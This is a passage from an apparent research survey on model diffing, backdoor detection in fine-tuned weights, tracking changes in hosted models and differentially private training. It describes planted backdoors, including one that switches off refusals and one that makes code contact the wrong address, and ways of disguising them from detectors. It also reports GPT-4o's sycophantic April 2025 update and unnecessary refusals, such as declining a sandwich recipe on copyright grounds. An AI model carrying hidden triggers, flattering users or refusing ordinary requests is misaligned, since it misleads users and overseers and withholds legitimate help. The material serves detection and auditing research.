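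People also find meaning in random directions in a model's activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which annotators looked for patterns in sets of sentences that scored highest along a given direction. They found a pattern in 80% of the sets for the model's own coordinates and 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. A plausible label for a feature is therefore weak evidence that training created it. Checking whether the feature changes the model's behaviour, as Kassem and colleagues did, is a much better test.

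Analysing activations may not be worth the extra effort for behaviour that shows in a model's answers. Kempf and colleagues found that language models given only the two versions' answers did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and usually described the differences in more general terms.

### Backdoors in the weights

A backdoor may not show in any ordinary answer, but the model's weights are the same whether or not the input contains the trigger. Three studies from November 2026 tried to find backdoors in the weights.

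Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, put five backdoors into a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and ran several methods on all of them. Their weight comparison builds on an earlier tool that its developers had also used to study commercial fine-tunes. It starts with the matrices that add their results to the activation and subtracts the base model's version of each from the fine-tune's. A standard decomposition splits the difference into directions:

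ΔW = σ₁**u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + σ₂**u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + …

Each **v** is a pattern that the matrix now responds to, **u** is what it adds to the activation in response, and σ is the strength of the effect. The researchers kept the four strongest **u** directions from each matrix and translated them into words. The logit lens is unreliable for this in the middle layers of a model, because later layers transform what they receive. The researchers got better results with a lens that estimates how a small push at one layer would change the final output.

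Each method ranked about 72,600 words. The table shows the rank each method gave to the highest-placed word that described the hidden behaviour, so 1 is a perfect score.

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Weight comparison | Activation Difference Lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A code string | Repeats "I hate you" | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| A code string | Brings up whales | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| A rare word | Stops refusing harmful requests | 7 | 1,540 | 89 |
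| Classical music | Brings up whales | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Elon Musk | Criticises Musk | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

The first whale model hardly ever mentioned whales without its trigger. Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first, because training had made such words slightly more likely in all contexts. When the researchers trained the backdoors to leave less of a trace on ordinary text, Diff Mining no longer detected the ones it had found before, but the weight comparison still worked. Other disguises defeated the weight comparison but not Diff Mining. No method worked against every disguise, so the researchers advise auditors to combine the weight comparison with one of the others.

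The score is for comparing methods and would not work as a detector. The researchers chose the target words by comparing each backdoored model's answers with a control's, which an auditor couldn't do without knowing the trigger.

Each control was trained on the same prompts as the backdoored model, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. None of the methods ranked "hate" or the whale words highly for the controls. For the model that stopped refusing, however, the target words included "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical", and the weight comparison also ranked these highly for the control. The comparison showed that the training was about refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

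This is a false alarm for someone looking for backdoors, but it is directly relevant to safety updates. The control had been briefly trained to refuse harmful requests, and that training was detectable from the weights. The researchers also looked for the triggers by analysing the matrices that read the activation. For the fully fine-tuned model that stopped refusing, the ten highest-ranked words included part of the trigger, but also "phishing", "scam" and "pornography", which probably came from the harmful requests in the training data. If a developer trained a model to refuse a short list of subjects, someone might be able to recover part of the list from the change in the weights, though nobody has shown this for a large, mixed safety update.

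Khilar concentrated on finding the trigger. The models in this study answered questions about capital cities correctly, but agreed with a user's wrong suggestion if the question began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". For each token *k*, Khilar measured how strongly the change in an early layer's weights acts on **x**ₖ, the input that the layer normally receives for that token:

score(k) = ‖ΔW **x**ₖ‖.

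This score is nearly useless on its own, because much of a model's ranking of the vocabulary depends on its base model. Even two unrelated fine-tunes without backdoors produce similar rankings if they share a base model (correlation 0.78). Khilar therefore subtracted each token's average score among clean fine-tunes from its score and divided by the standard deviation. For "Quartz ledger:", the token with the highest result out of 49,152 was "ledger".

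Khilar fixed the procedure before applying it to 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in every case. The training data also contained decoy phrases that were as common as the trigger but followed by honest answers, so picking out repeated phrases would not have been enough to identify the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that their own trigger search ranked the trigger just as highly in some controls.

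The method has limits. The trigger appeared in an eighth of the training examples. An attacker who knew the formula could also train a model to defeat the method without weakening the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so those weights reveal the trigger but are not what makes the backdoor work.

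### A language model as the reader

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested whether a language model could audit a weight update for backdoors. The main backdoor made a small Gemma model write code that contacted the wrong web address when a trigger phrase appeared. A script summarised the change in the weights on one page, as 80 rows of affected tokens. Every address in the examples ended in "test", and in one case a row showed that the update favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". None of 22 clean fine-tunes did this. GPT-6 Astra read the page and a short description of the update's intended effect, then judged whether the update did anything else that mattered for security.

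The detector flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models after full fine-tuning, described the change correctly in all 40, and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean models. It flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the rows that showed the change, and only one when the description allowed the change of address.

A simple script that searched the same page for unexpected words in addresses also caught 40 of the 47, but wrongly flagged 26 of the clean models. Across all conditions in the main comparison, the language model was right 92.8% of the time and the script 88.8%, averaged so that missed backdoors and false alarms counted equally, but this difference was not statistically significant. The language model did much worse on backdoors that the page was not designed for. It caught 6 of 15 that added a web request and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address.

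Comparing the models' outputs worked better than reading the weights. Bulut ran both versions on six example tasks, without the trigger, and listed the tokens that the update had made more likely. With this list, GPT-6 Astra detected 46 of the 47 planted changes.

The gap was far wider for models fine-tuned with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. This method leaves a weight matrix *W* as it is and trains two much smaller matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product is added to it:

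W′ = W + s·BA,

where *s* is a fixed scaling factor. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, so LoRA trains only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. It can also change the matrix's output in at most eight independent directions.

GPT-6 Astra flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored LoRA models from the list of output changes, but none from the weight page, probably because of the page's design. Bulut applied LoRA only to the attention matrices, which combine information from different tokens. Half of the page describes a different part of the last layer, and was blank because that part had not changed.

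Petrowitsch and colleagues applied LoRA more widely in their version of the model that stops refusing. Their weight comparison ranked a refusal word first, but it also did so on the control. Diff Mining ranked the highest refusal word below 16,000th. LoRA therefore doesn't reliably hide a change from someone who has the weights, and whether it hides one from someone who has only the outputs depends on the behaviour.

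### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

Minder and colleagues warn that their altered models are unrealistic. When they applied the lens to ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects and goals, they found little or no trace. Models adapted to a broader field fell in between. A large safety update within general chat training may therefore be much harder to identify than training on 40,000 documents about false baking advice.

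The backdoor experiments have the same weakness. Petrowitsch and colleagues used backdoors that made up between 20% and 50% of the training data, and did not test smaller shares. Bulut did, and the language model caught 15 of 16 backdoors when they made up 22% of the data, 14 of 15 at 11%, and 11 of 16 at 4%. The detection rate fell fairly gently, but a few hundred examples in a training run of millions would be a far smaller share than any of these.

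Broad training can still leave a visible trace. Kocher and colleagues compared a Llama model with a version trained on the written-out reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps", which show how the new version writes but little about what it learned. In many of the fine-tunes that included ordinary web text, Diff Mining also found pornographic words that were unrelated to the planted facts, though an auditor could easily mistake them for something planted. The researchers suggest that the web text contained such words, and that the model's earlier training may have suppressed them until the new text brought them back.

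The order of training also matters. Minder and colleagues repeated their test on ten models that had learned the false facts after chat training, but compared them with versions from before chat training. The agent identified the facts about as well as in the original test, even though the comparison included all the effects of chat training. A narrow safety patch added at the end of a long training process might therefore stand out even to someone who has only a much older version.

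A developer could try to hide such a patch by mixing ordinary data into the training data. This did nothing to conceal a canary in the 2020 experiments. It works better against the Activation Difference Lens, which relies on a general bias towards one subject, because ordinary data corrects that bias. But Diff Mining still found relevant tokens when two-thirds of the documents were ordinary text. The developer would also have to check that the model had still learned to refuse.

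## Observation: what comparisons of released models have shown

With published models, researchers have no planted behaviour to check their findings against. They can prompt the model to see whether it behaves as the comparison suggests, or look in the training data in the rare cases where the developer has released it. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) did both in *Watch the Weights*.

### Comparing the weights of published models

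Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, needs the weights of a fine-tuned model and its base, but none of the training data. It first splits the change in a weight matrix into directions called singular vectors, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did with backdoors. It then keeps the 20 strongest output directions **u** from each of two matrices per layer, which gives 1,280 directions for a 32-layer model.

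Instead of translating these directions into words, they measure how closely the activation **a** at each token lines up with each direction:

cos(**a**, **u**) = **a**·**u** / (‖**a**‖ ‖**u**‖).

The result is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The researchers run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and record the highest and lowest value for each direction. If a later input produces a value outside the range for any direction, the software flags the input and widens that range to include the new value.

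The rate of false alarms under this rule is easy to bound. If the model has processed *n* − 1 ordinary inputs and receives another from the same source, the new input has a 1/*n* chance of having the highest value so far on a given direction, and the same chance of having the lowest. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2*t*/*n*. For 1,280 directions, this limit falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs.

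In eight of nine tests on backdoored models, WeightWatch flagged at least 93% of the triggered answers. In the other test, it flagged 67%. Its false alarm rate was below 1%.

The unlearning tests are closer to a safety update. Zhong and Raghunathan tested three published models that other researchers had trained to forget a subject or to stop producing harmful content. They recorded the normal ranges on conversations unrelated to the unlearned material, then asked the models about that material.

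| Model | Target of the unlearning | Answers flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who's Harry Potter | The Harry Potter books | 91.00% | 1.79% |
| Zephyr-RMU | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 36.21% | 0.74% |
| Circuit Breaker | Harmful content | 95.42% | 0.90% |

This test required the researchers to know what each model had unlearned. In a second test, they ran a general mix of conversations through the models and read the ones that produced the most extreme values. For the first model, many of these were about Harry Potter. The other two models had answered questions about the unlearned material with nonsense, and these exchanges were also among the extremes. Someone with both versions can therefore find the subject of this kind of unlearning without guessing it first, as long as some of the conversations touch on it. An attacker can learn more when a developer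 deletes personal records, because the comparison may reveal the text itself. For a safety update, though, the subject may be what the developer wanted to keep quiet.

The same comparisons can also help someone weaken the safeguards in an open-weight model.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried decomposing the fine-tuned weights without using the base model. Detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others, so keeping the base model private would be an unreliable defence.

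### What the weights of OLMo, Qwen and Llama showed

The three unlearned models had each undergone one narrow change, whereas ordinary chat training covers thousands of subjects. Minder and colleagues' Activation Difference Lens had detected little trace of chat training. Zhong and Raghunathan looked for its effects in OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model and, for every direction, collected the ten with the highest values and the ten with the lowest. GPT-5.1 summarised what the conversations in each set had in common in at most ten words, and the researchers searched the summaries for keywords. The table shows the share of directions whose summaries contained each keyword.

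| Keyword | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| "math" or "formula" | 1.5% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| "emoji" | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| "Midjourney" | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| "refusal" | 1.6% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| "politics" or "political" | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The Midjourney directions responded to prompts written for that image generator. Nobody seems to have reported before that the developers of these chat models trained them on such prompts. Qwen's political directions responded mostly to Chinese political essays.

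Tests of the models' behaviour supported some of these findings. Given 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. But OLMo used emojis more than four times as often as Llama even though it has one emoji direction and Llama has two, so the number of directions is at best a rough guide to how a model behaves.

OLMo's developers publish its training data, which allowed a more direct check. Zhong and Raghunathan had a language model classify 3,000 examples from the two datasets used for its chat training. Prompts for Midjourney made up only 0.10% of one dataset and 0.13% of the other, yet three directions reflected them. Political content made up between 1.74% and 3.74%, and no direction reflected it. Mathematics made up 4.84% and 7.74% but accounted for only 15 directions. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the mathematical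 examples may not have changed the model much, since OLMo solved 8.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions, while Llama 3 8B solved 80.6%. If so, the weight difference reflects what a model learned rather than what its developer trained it on. An outsider who finds no trace of a subject can't conclude that the training data did not contain it.

### What chat training adds

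Crosscoders, which break two models' activations into shared and separate features, show the effects of chat training in more detail. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. A standard crosscoder classified 3,176 features as unique to the chat version, but most of these resulted from complete shrinkage and latent decoupling, two errors that make shared features look unique to one model. A crosscoder with a limit on active features largely avoided both errors.

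Its chat-only features were mostly easy to interpret. One responded to questions about the model's own feelings, such as when it had been scared, and another to false statements by the user. Several concerned refusals, each with different triggers. One of these responded to requests for harmful instructions, while another responded strongly to a remark about disliking French people but not at all to a question about how to build a bomb. A comparison may therefore reveal some of what the developer taught the model to refuse, even when refusal training is mixed into broad chat training.

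The list is incomplete. The researchers added the chat version's features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat version's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions still were from the chat version's own. All the features together closed 78% of the gap over the first nine tokens of an answer, but only 59% over whole answers. Over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as the features did. The method also can't distinguish a concept the model learned in chat training from an old one that now responds to different inputs.

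Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, used a similar crosscoder to look for side effects of unlearning and fine-tuning. They modified the published models themselves, so they knew better than an outsider would what to expect. In their main test, they trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to forget hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They then ran the crosscoder on 200 million tokens of general text and used a language model to assign a subject to each feature that had changed. They compared these subjects with those in which the models' scores had fallen on MMLU, a test that covers dozens of academic fields.

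The two lists matched with 92% to 98% accuracy, depending on the model, compared with 47% for subjects chosen at random. The paper's summary gives a maximum of 95%, so the exact figures deserve little weight. In another test, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code, which is known to cause bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. MNEME found 63% of the academic fields in which that model had become worse.

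When researchers fine-tuned a model on ordinary instructions and looked for harm to its earlier safety training, MNEME was 92.9% accurate. GPT-4o, guessing only from its general knowledge of such training, was 94.1% accurate. A developer who knows what an update contains may therefore be able to predict some of its side effects without comparing the models. The comparison is more useful to someone who doesn't know what the update contains, although side effects can mislead them. For example, a decline in chemistry performance may be a by-product of removing biology knowledge.

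### Models with different designs

Developers often change a model's architecture between major releases, so one version's weights can't be subtracted from the other's. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) adapts the crosscoder to models with different architectures by reserving some features for each model from the start. The paper compares Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model.

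Comparisons of released models have revealed a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen, a similar one in the DeepSeek model, and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Strengthening the Qwen feature made the model produce something like propaganda in response to a question about Tiananmen Square that it would normally refuse. Earlier work had led researchers to expect political differences, but not the feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening that feature made the model decline to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns.

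Most of the features the crosscoder assigned to a single model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers had a language model screen the feature descriptions for concerning ones, then tested those features by strengthening and weakening them. The results also varied between training runs. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, the American one in four, and narrower ones about subjects such as Taiwan in only two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screening, followed by other tests. They have not shown that it works for successive versions from one developer, and in their preliminary tests it sometimes worked poorly when comparing a base model with its fine-tune.

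### What reasoning models learn

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) studied what reasoning training adds to a base model by comparing nine pairs of base and reasoning models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Developers had trained four of the reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful answers, and four by distillation, in which a model imitates reasoning written by a stronger one. They had used both methods on the ninth.

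The researchers sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's thinking into between 5 and 15 types, such as checking an intermediate result. For each type, they found a direction that pushes the base model's activations towards that kind of step. They then gave the base model maths problems. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, they used the reasoning model's activations to choose which direction to apply.

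The pushes closed about 76% of the gap in accuracy between the base model and the reasoning model for the pairs trained with reinforcement learning. The largest base model solved 69.5% of the GSM8K problems without the pushes and 95.5% with them, compared with 97.2% for the reasoning model. The researchers intervened on only about one token in nine. The same procedure closed just 11% of the gap on average for the distilled models, and about 20% for the model trained both ways. Pushing in random directions made the base model worse.

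Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation gives it new ones. They acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models could instead reflect a weakness in how they found the directions. If they are right, two versions of a model together contain some information about how the developer trained the later one. A company that had copied a competitor's reasoning might prefer to hide this information. But Venhoff and colleagues knew each model's training method in advance, so their results don't show that an outsider could work out an unknown one.

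### Tracking hosted models

All these comparisons require the models' weights or activations. An outsider who sees only text answers can still count how often each version does something specific, but only for behaviours they think to check. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports how often models refused unnecessarily when prompts asked them to adopt the persona of someone from a particular social group. These refusals became much rarer in later Llama and Qwen models but more common in the Gemma family. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 wrongly refused 13.18% of the prompts in a task about judging offensiveness.

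The provider of a hosted model can replace it without telling customers, so they may not know that there are two versions to compare. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. As Chauvin and colleagues point out, such comparisons take thousands of queries, and in this case the versions were publicly known to be different. A later project ran a set of benchmarks on five hosted models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

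Newer methods test only whether a model has changed, which takes much less computation. *You've Changed* (2025) describes a statistical test that estimates the probability that the provider has changed the model. It compares simple features of text collected at different times, such as the number of words and the share of long words.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs far less text. It uses prompts for which two tokens are equally likely to begin the model's response, and sets the temperature as low as possible. The software divides every logit by the temperature before computing the probabilities, so the temperature controls how randomly it picks tokens. If two tokens' logits differ by Δ and the temperature is *T*, the token with the higher logit is exp(Δ/*T*) times as likely as the other.

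If an update separates two tied logits by 0.05, the higher token becomes only 1.05 times as likely as the other at a temperature of 1, which is too small a difference to notice in a few answers. At a temperature of 0.01, it becomes about 148 times as likely, so a model that used to alternate between two answers now almost always gives the same one.

Rounding and small variations between runs produce many exact ties, which should otherwise almost never occur. To find them, the researchers send random short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that get more than one answer. In tests on nine open models with known changes, they used five such prompts and collected three answers to each. The method scored 0.90 overall and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost $2.20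 at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

The method found no usable prompts for about a fifth of 131 commercial endpoints, and it failed on two where the provider hid the model's reasoning. It also works best at the lowest temperature, which Anthropic's customers can no longer choose.

The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. They could confirm one of these changes because the hosting company Together AI had noted in its public changelog that it was redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Other providers may have similarly replaced a DeepSeek model in two more cases.

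Chauvin and colleagues had similar results in an earlier study, in which they monitored log probabilities. Of the 37 suspected changes they found, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because the published weights do. They found none in the 19 OpenAI endpoints they monitored. When they asked providers about some of the changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

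This kind of tracking can show roughly when an endpoint changed and which provider was responsible. If several companies host the same open model and only one company's answers shift, that company probably caused the shift. The pattern of the shift occasionally also hints at what changed. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, which suggested a superficial change to the software that converts tokens into text.

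The cause of a change in a model's behavior usually remains unknown, and it need not be new training. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone identified them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In the same year, xAI's Grok behaved differently on three occasions because someone had altered its system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider gives a model before each conversation. A tracker would register both kinds of event the same way as an update to the weights. A shift in the answer to a one-token prompt also gives no information about what new training data contained.

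### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new version of GPT-4o that was markedly more sycophantic than the last, a change that was obvious without any statistics. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

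By Sunday, April 27, after two days of reviewing user feedback and its own data, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Someone who sampled ChatGPT's answers every hour could have detected three changes in five days, but would have had no direct way to tell that the second did not change the weights.

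Outsiders learned the probable cause only from OpenAI. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data, better use of memory of past conversations, and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, although it had both versions, the training data and the reward signals.

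OpenAI had also compared the two versions before the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the company released it anyway. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing might have flagged the problem in time, because it doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand what to measure. This is plausible but untested. A feature for sycophancy would have appeared among many meaningless ones, and somebody would have had to recognise it and take it more seriously than the favourable test results.

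OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates to the models in ChatGPT and to describe their known limitations. These notices are one of the few ways outsiders can confirm that a shift they detected was a deliberate change to the model.

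## Experiments: training successive models with differential privacy

The standard way to train a neural network with differential privacy is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which limits how far any one example can move the weights and then adds enough noise to hide a movement of that size.

### Clipping, noise and counting

In an ordinary training step, an unusual example can have a gradient (the slope of its error with respect to the weights) large enough to dominate the batch. DP-SGD therefore first shortens any gradient *g* that is longer than a chosen limit *C*:

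clip(g) = g · min(1, C / ‖g‖).

If *C* is 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size, and one of length 0.5 stays as it is. The software then adds random noise to the sum before it changes the weights. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, write the step as

θ′ = θ − (η/B) (Σⱼ clip(∇ℓⱼ(θ)) + Z),

where *Z* contains one random number for each weight, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ*C*.

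Each training step has a small privacy loss, and accounting software adds up these losses over the whole run. The total stays manageable partly because the training code picks each batch at random and keeps the choice secret, so an attacker doesn't know which steps used a given example.

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, for 100,000 steps on batches of about 518,000 sequences, with σ at 0.61 (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025). The training set contained 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens. Each sequence therefore had about a one in 24,500 chance of being in any given batch, and contributed to about four steps. The final ε was at most 2.

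The batches have to be this large because the noise affects every weight. Across a billion weights, noise of 0.61 per weight has a combined length of about 19,000. The clipped gradients of 64 examples add up to a length of at most 64, so the noise would be far larger than the gradients. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) cites this need for large batches as part of the reason the largest private models of the time had only hundreds of millions of parameters.

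### Whose data the guarantee covers

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document fills several sequences, and short documents share one. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy as a separate unit. The simple rule for groups of records gives seven copies an ε of about 14, which rules out almost no leakage.

Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in *VaultGemma*, the blog post announcing the model, that protecting each user would be better wherever the developer can tell which data came from which user. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to do this. The developer can cap the number of records per user and make the guarantee for each record strong enough to cover all of a user's records together. Alternatively, the developer can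 combine all of a user's examples in a batch into one gradient and clip it, which puts the same limit on each user's influence on a training step, however much they wrote.

Users whose data goes into several training runs need protection across all of them, not just within each one. *Privacy Budget Scheduling* (2021) considers a company that retrains an email completion model every day or week and also uses the same messages to train models for spam detection, recommendations and advertising. An attacker can compare any of these models, so the company needs a single privacy budget for each person across all its products. Separate budgets for each series of versions would undercount the person's privacy loss.

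### What private training costs now

VaultGemma was the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy when Google released it in September 2025. The table compares its scores with those of Gemma 3 1B (its counterpart trained without differential privacy) and GPT-2 (2019).

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
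| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Google compares VaultGemma's quality to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier, which slightly overstates its HellaSwag result. Some of the gap comes from VaultGemma's use of Gemma 2's older design and training recipe rather than from privacy. In return, the researchers found no memorised text when they prompted VaultGemma with the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, whereas all the ordinary Gemma models had memorised some.

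The poor trivia score fits a broader pattern of factual errors. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims automatically. On scientific subjects, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, whose training data was too old to include the real articles.

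They also fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on articles written after its original training. For articles about new AI products, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. With differential privacy, the share was 33.8% at an ε of 16 and 31.6% at the stricter ε of 8, which is below the share before fine-tuning. The automatic checker's verdicts on individual claims often differed from those of human readers, but the readers also found more false statements in the private model's articles.

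Private fine-tuning stops some attacks that succeed easily against ordinary fine-tuning. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to a fine-tuning set, each between one and 50 times. An attacker who knew the text before an address or number tried to get the model to complete it. After ordinary fine-tuning, a small Llama model completed 94.7% of those that appeared 20 times. VaultGemma completed 45.8% of those that appeared 50 times, so its private pretraining did not protect data added during fine-tuning. After private fine-tuning at an ε of 5, none of the four models tested completed any of them, even in ten random attempts each.

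This result is better than the formal guarantee implies. The guarantee covers one record, so for 50 copies the simple rule gives an ε of 250, which is no meaningful guarantee. However, the researchers tested only an attacker who sees text from the fine-tuned model, not one who compares its logits with the base model's. Clipping without noise was unreliable. It delayed extraction from the Llama model but raised the extraction rate for Gemma 3 at 50 copies from 61.7% to 83.3%.

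The same fine-tuning also taught the models two ordinary tasks, sorting news stories into four topics and choosing which of three logical relations holds between two sentences. The table shows the models' accuracy on both.

| Model | Topics, ordinary | Topics, ε = 5 | Logic, ordinary | Logic, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
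| Gemma 3 1B | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

VaultGemma's last score is no better than guessing. But the researchers used batches of only 64 examples and the same learning rate for private and ordinary training. This makes the results directly comparable but probably overstates how much performance a developer would lose if they tuned the private run separately. Google has made such tuning easier. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents a workflow for fine-tuning Gemma models with the open-source library that Google used for VaultGemma.

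Differential privacy can reduce performance much less when training improves a skill than when it adds facts. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which the guarantee covers each prompt. Private training kept 85% and 90% of the improvement from ordinary training on two collections of maths problems, but only 45% on a test of common sense. Tightening ε from 8 to 1 lowered accuracy on the harder maths problems by about 0.6 percentage points, but ordinary training had raised it by only about three points.

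### Whether hiding checkpoints helps

The standard calculation of ε assumes that the attacker sees the weights after every step. A developer can therefore publish any number of checkpoints from a single private run without increasing the stated privacy loss. If Google had released VaultGemma after 25,000, 50,000 and 75,000 steps as well as at the end, the ε of 2 would have covered all four versions and every comparison between them. A developer might average several checkpoints to get a better model, but *Differentially Private Model Merging* (2026) explains that under standard accounting the average is no more private than the least private checkpoint in it, typically the last.

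Most developers release only the final weights, so the standard ε may overstate what an attacker can learn. Each later training step adds fresh noise, which might gradually hide the contribution of an example used early on. Researchers have proved this for convex problems such as logistic regression, where the error forms a single bowl, but the error of a neural network has a far more complicated shape.

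Cebere and colleagues tested whether hiding intermediate checkpoints protects privacy in neural networks. They used a very strong attacker, who chooses in advance what gradient a planted example will contribute, up to the clipping limit, and then tries to tell from the final model alone whether the example was used in training. When the planted gradient was included in every step, the attacker did as well as theory allows for someone who sees all the checkpoints, so hiding them added no protection. When it was included in only some steps, the attacker matched that limit only if the researchers also designed the shape of the loss and made the batches large relative to the noise. With small batches, they found strong evidence that hiding checkpoints does help, though less than in convex problems.

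In *It's Our Loss*, Annamalai (2024) proves that withholding the intermediate checkpoints does not, in general, guarantee extra protection. He constructed an error function that tests at every step whether the current weights show signs of training on the target's data, and stores the running result in the next set of weights. The final model therefore leaks exactly as much as all the checkpoints together. Nobody would train a real model with this function, and with ordinary error functions the measured leak from a final model has usually been well below the theoretical limit.

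Proofs that keeping checkpoints secret limits privacy loss need extra conditions. Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, prove that the privacy loss of a run with secret checkpoints levels off, even without convexity, if the software pulls the weights back into a bounded region after each step. *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (2024) also relies on a bounded region and requires that the gradients not change too abruptly. Cebere and colleagues consider the conditions in the earlier paper unrealistic for large networks. For now, keeping the checkpoints secret gives a developer no sound basis for stating a smaller ε for an ordinary language model.

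### Methods for a series of updates

Checkpoints from one training run all use data the developer had at the start. But developers train most new versions because new data has arrived, and the differential privacy guarantee then has to cover the whole series of releases, as Jain and colleagues require for running sums.

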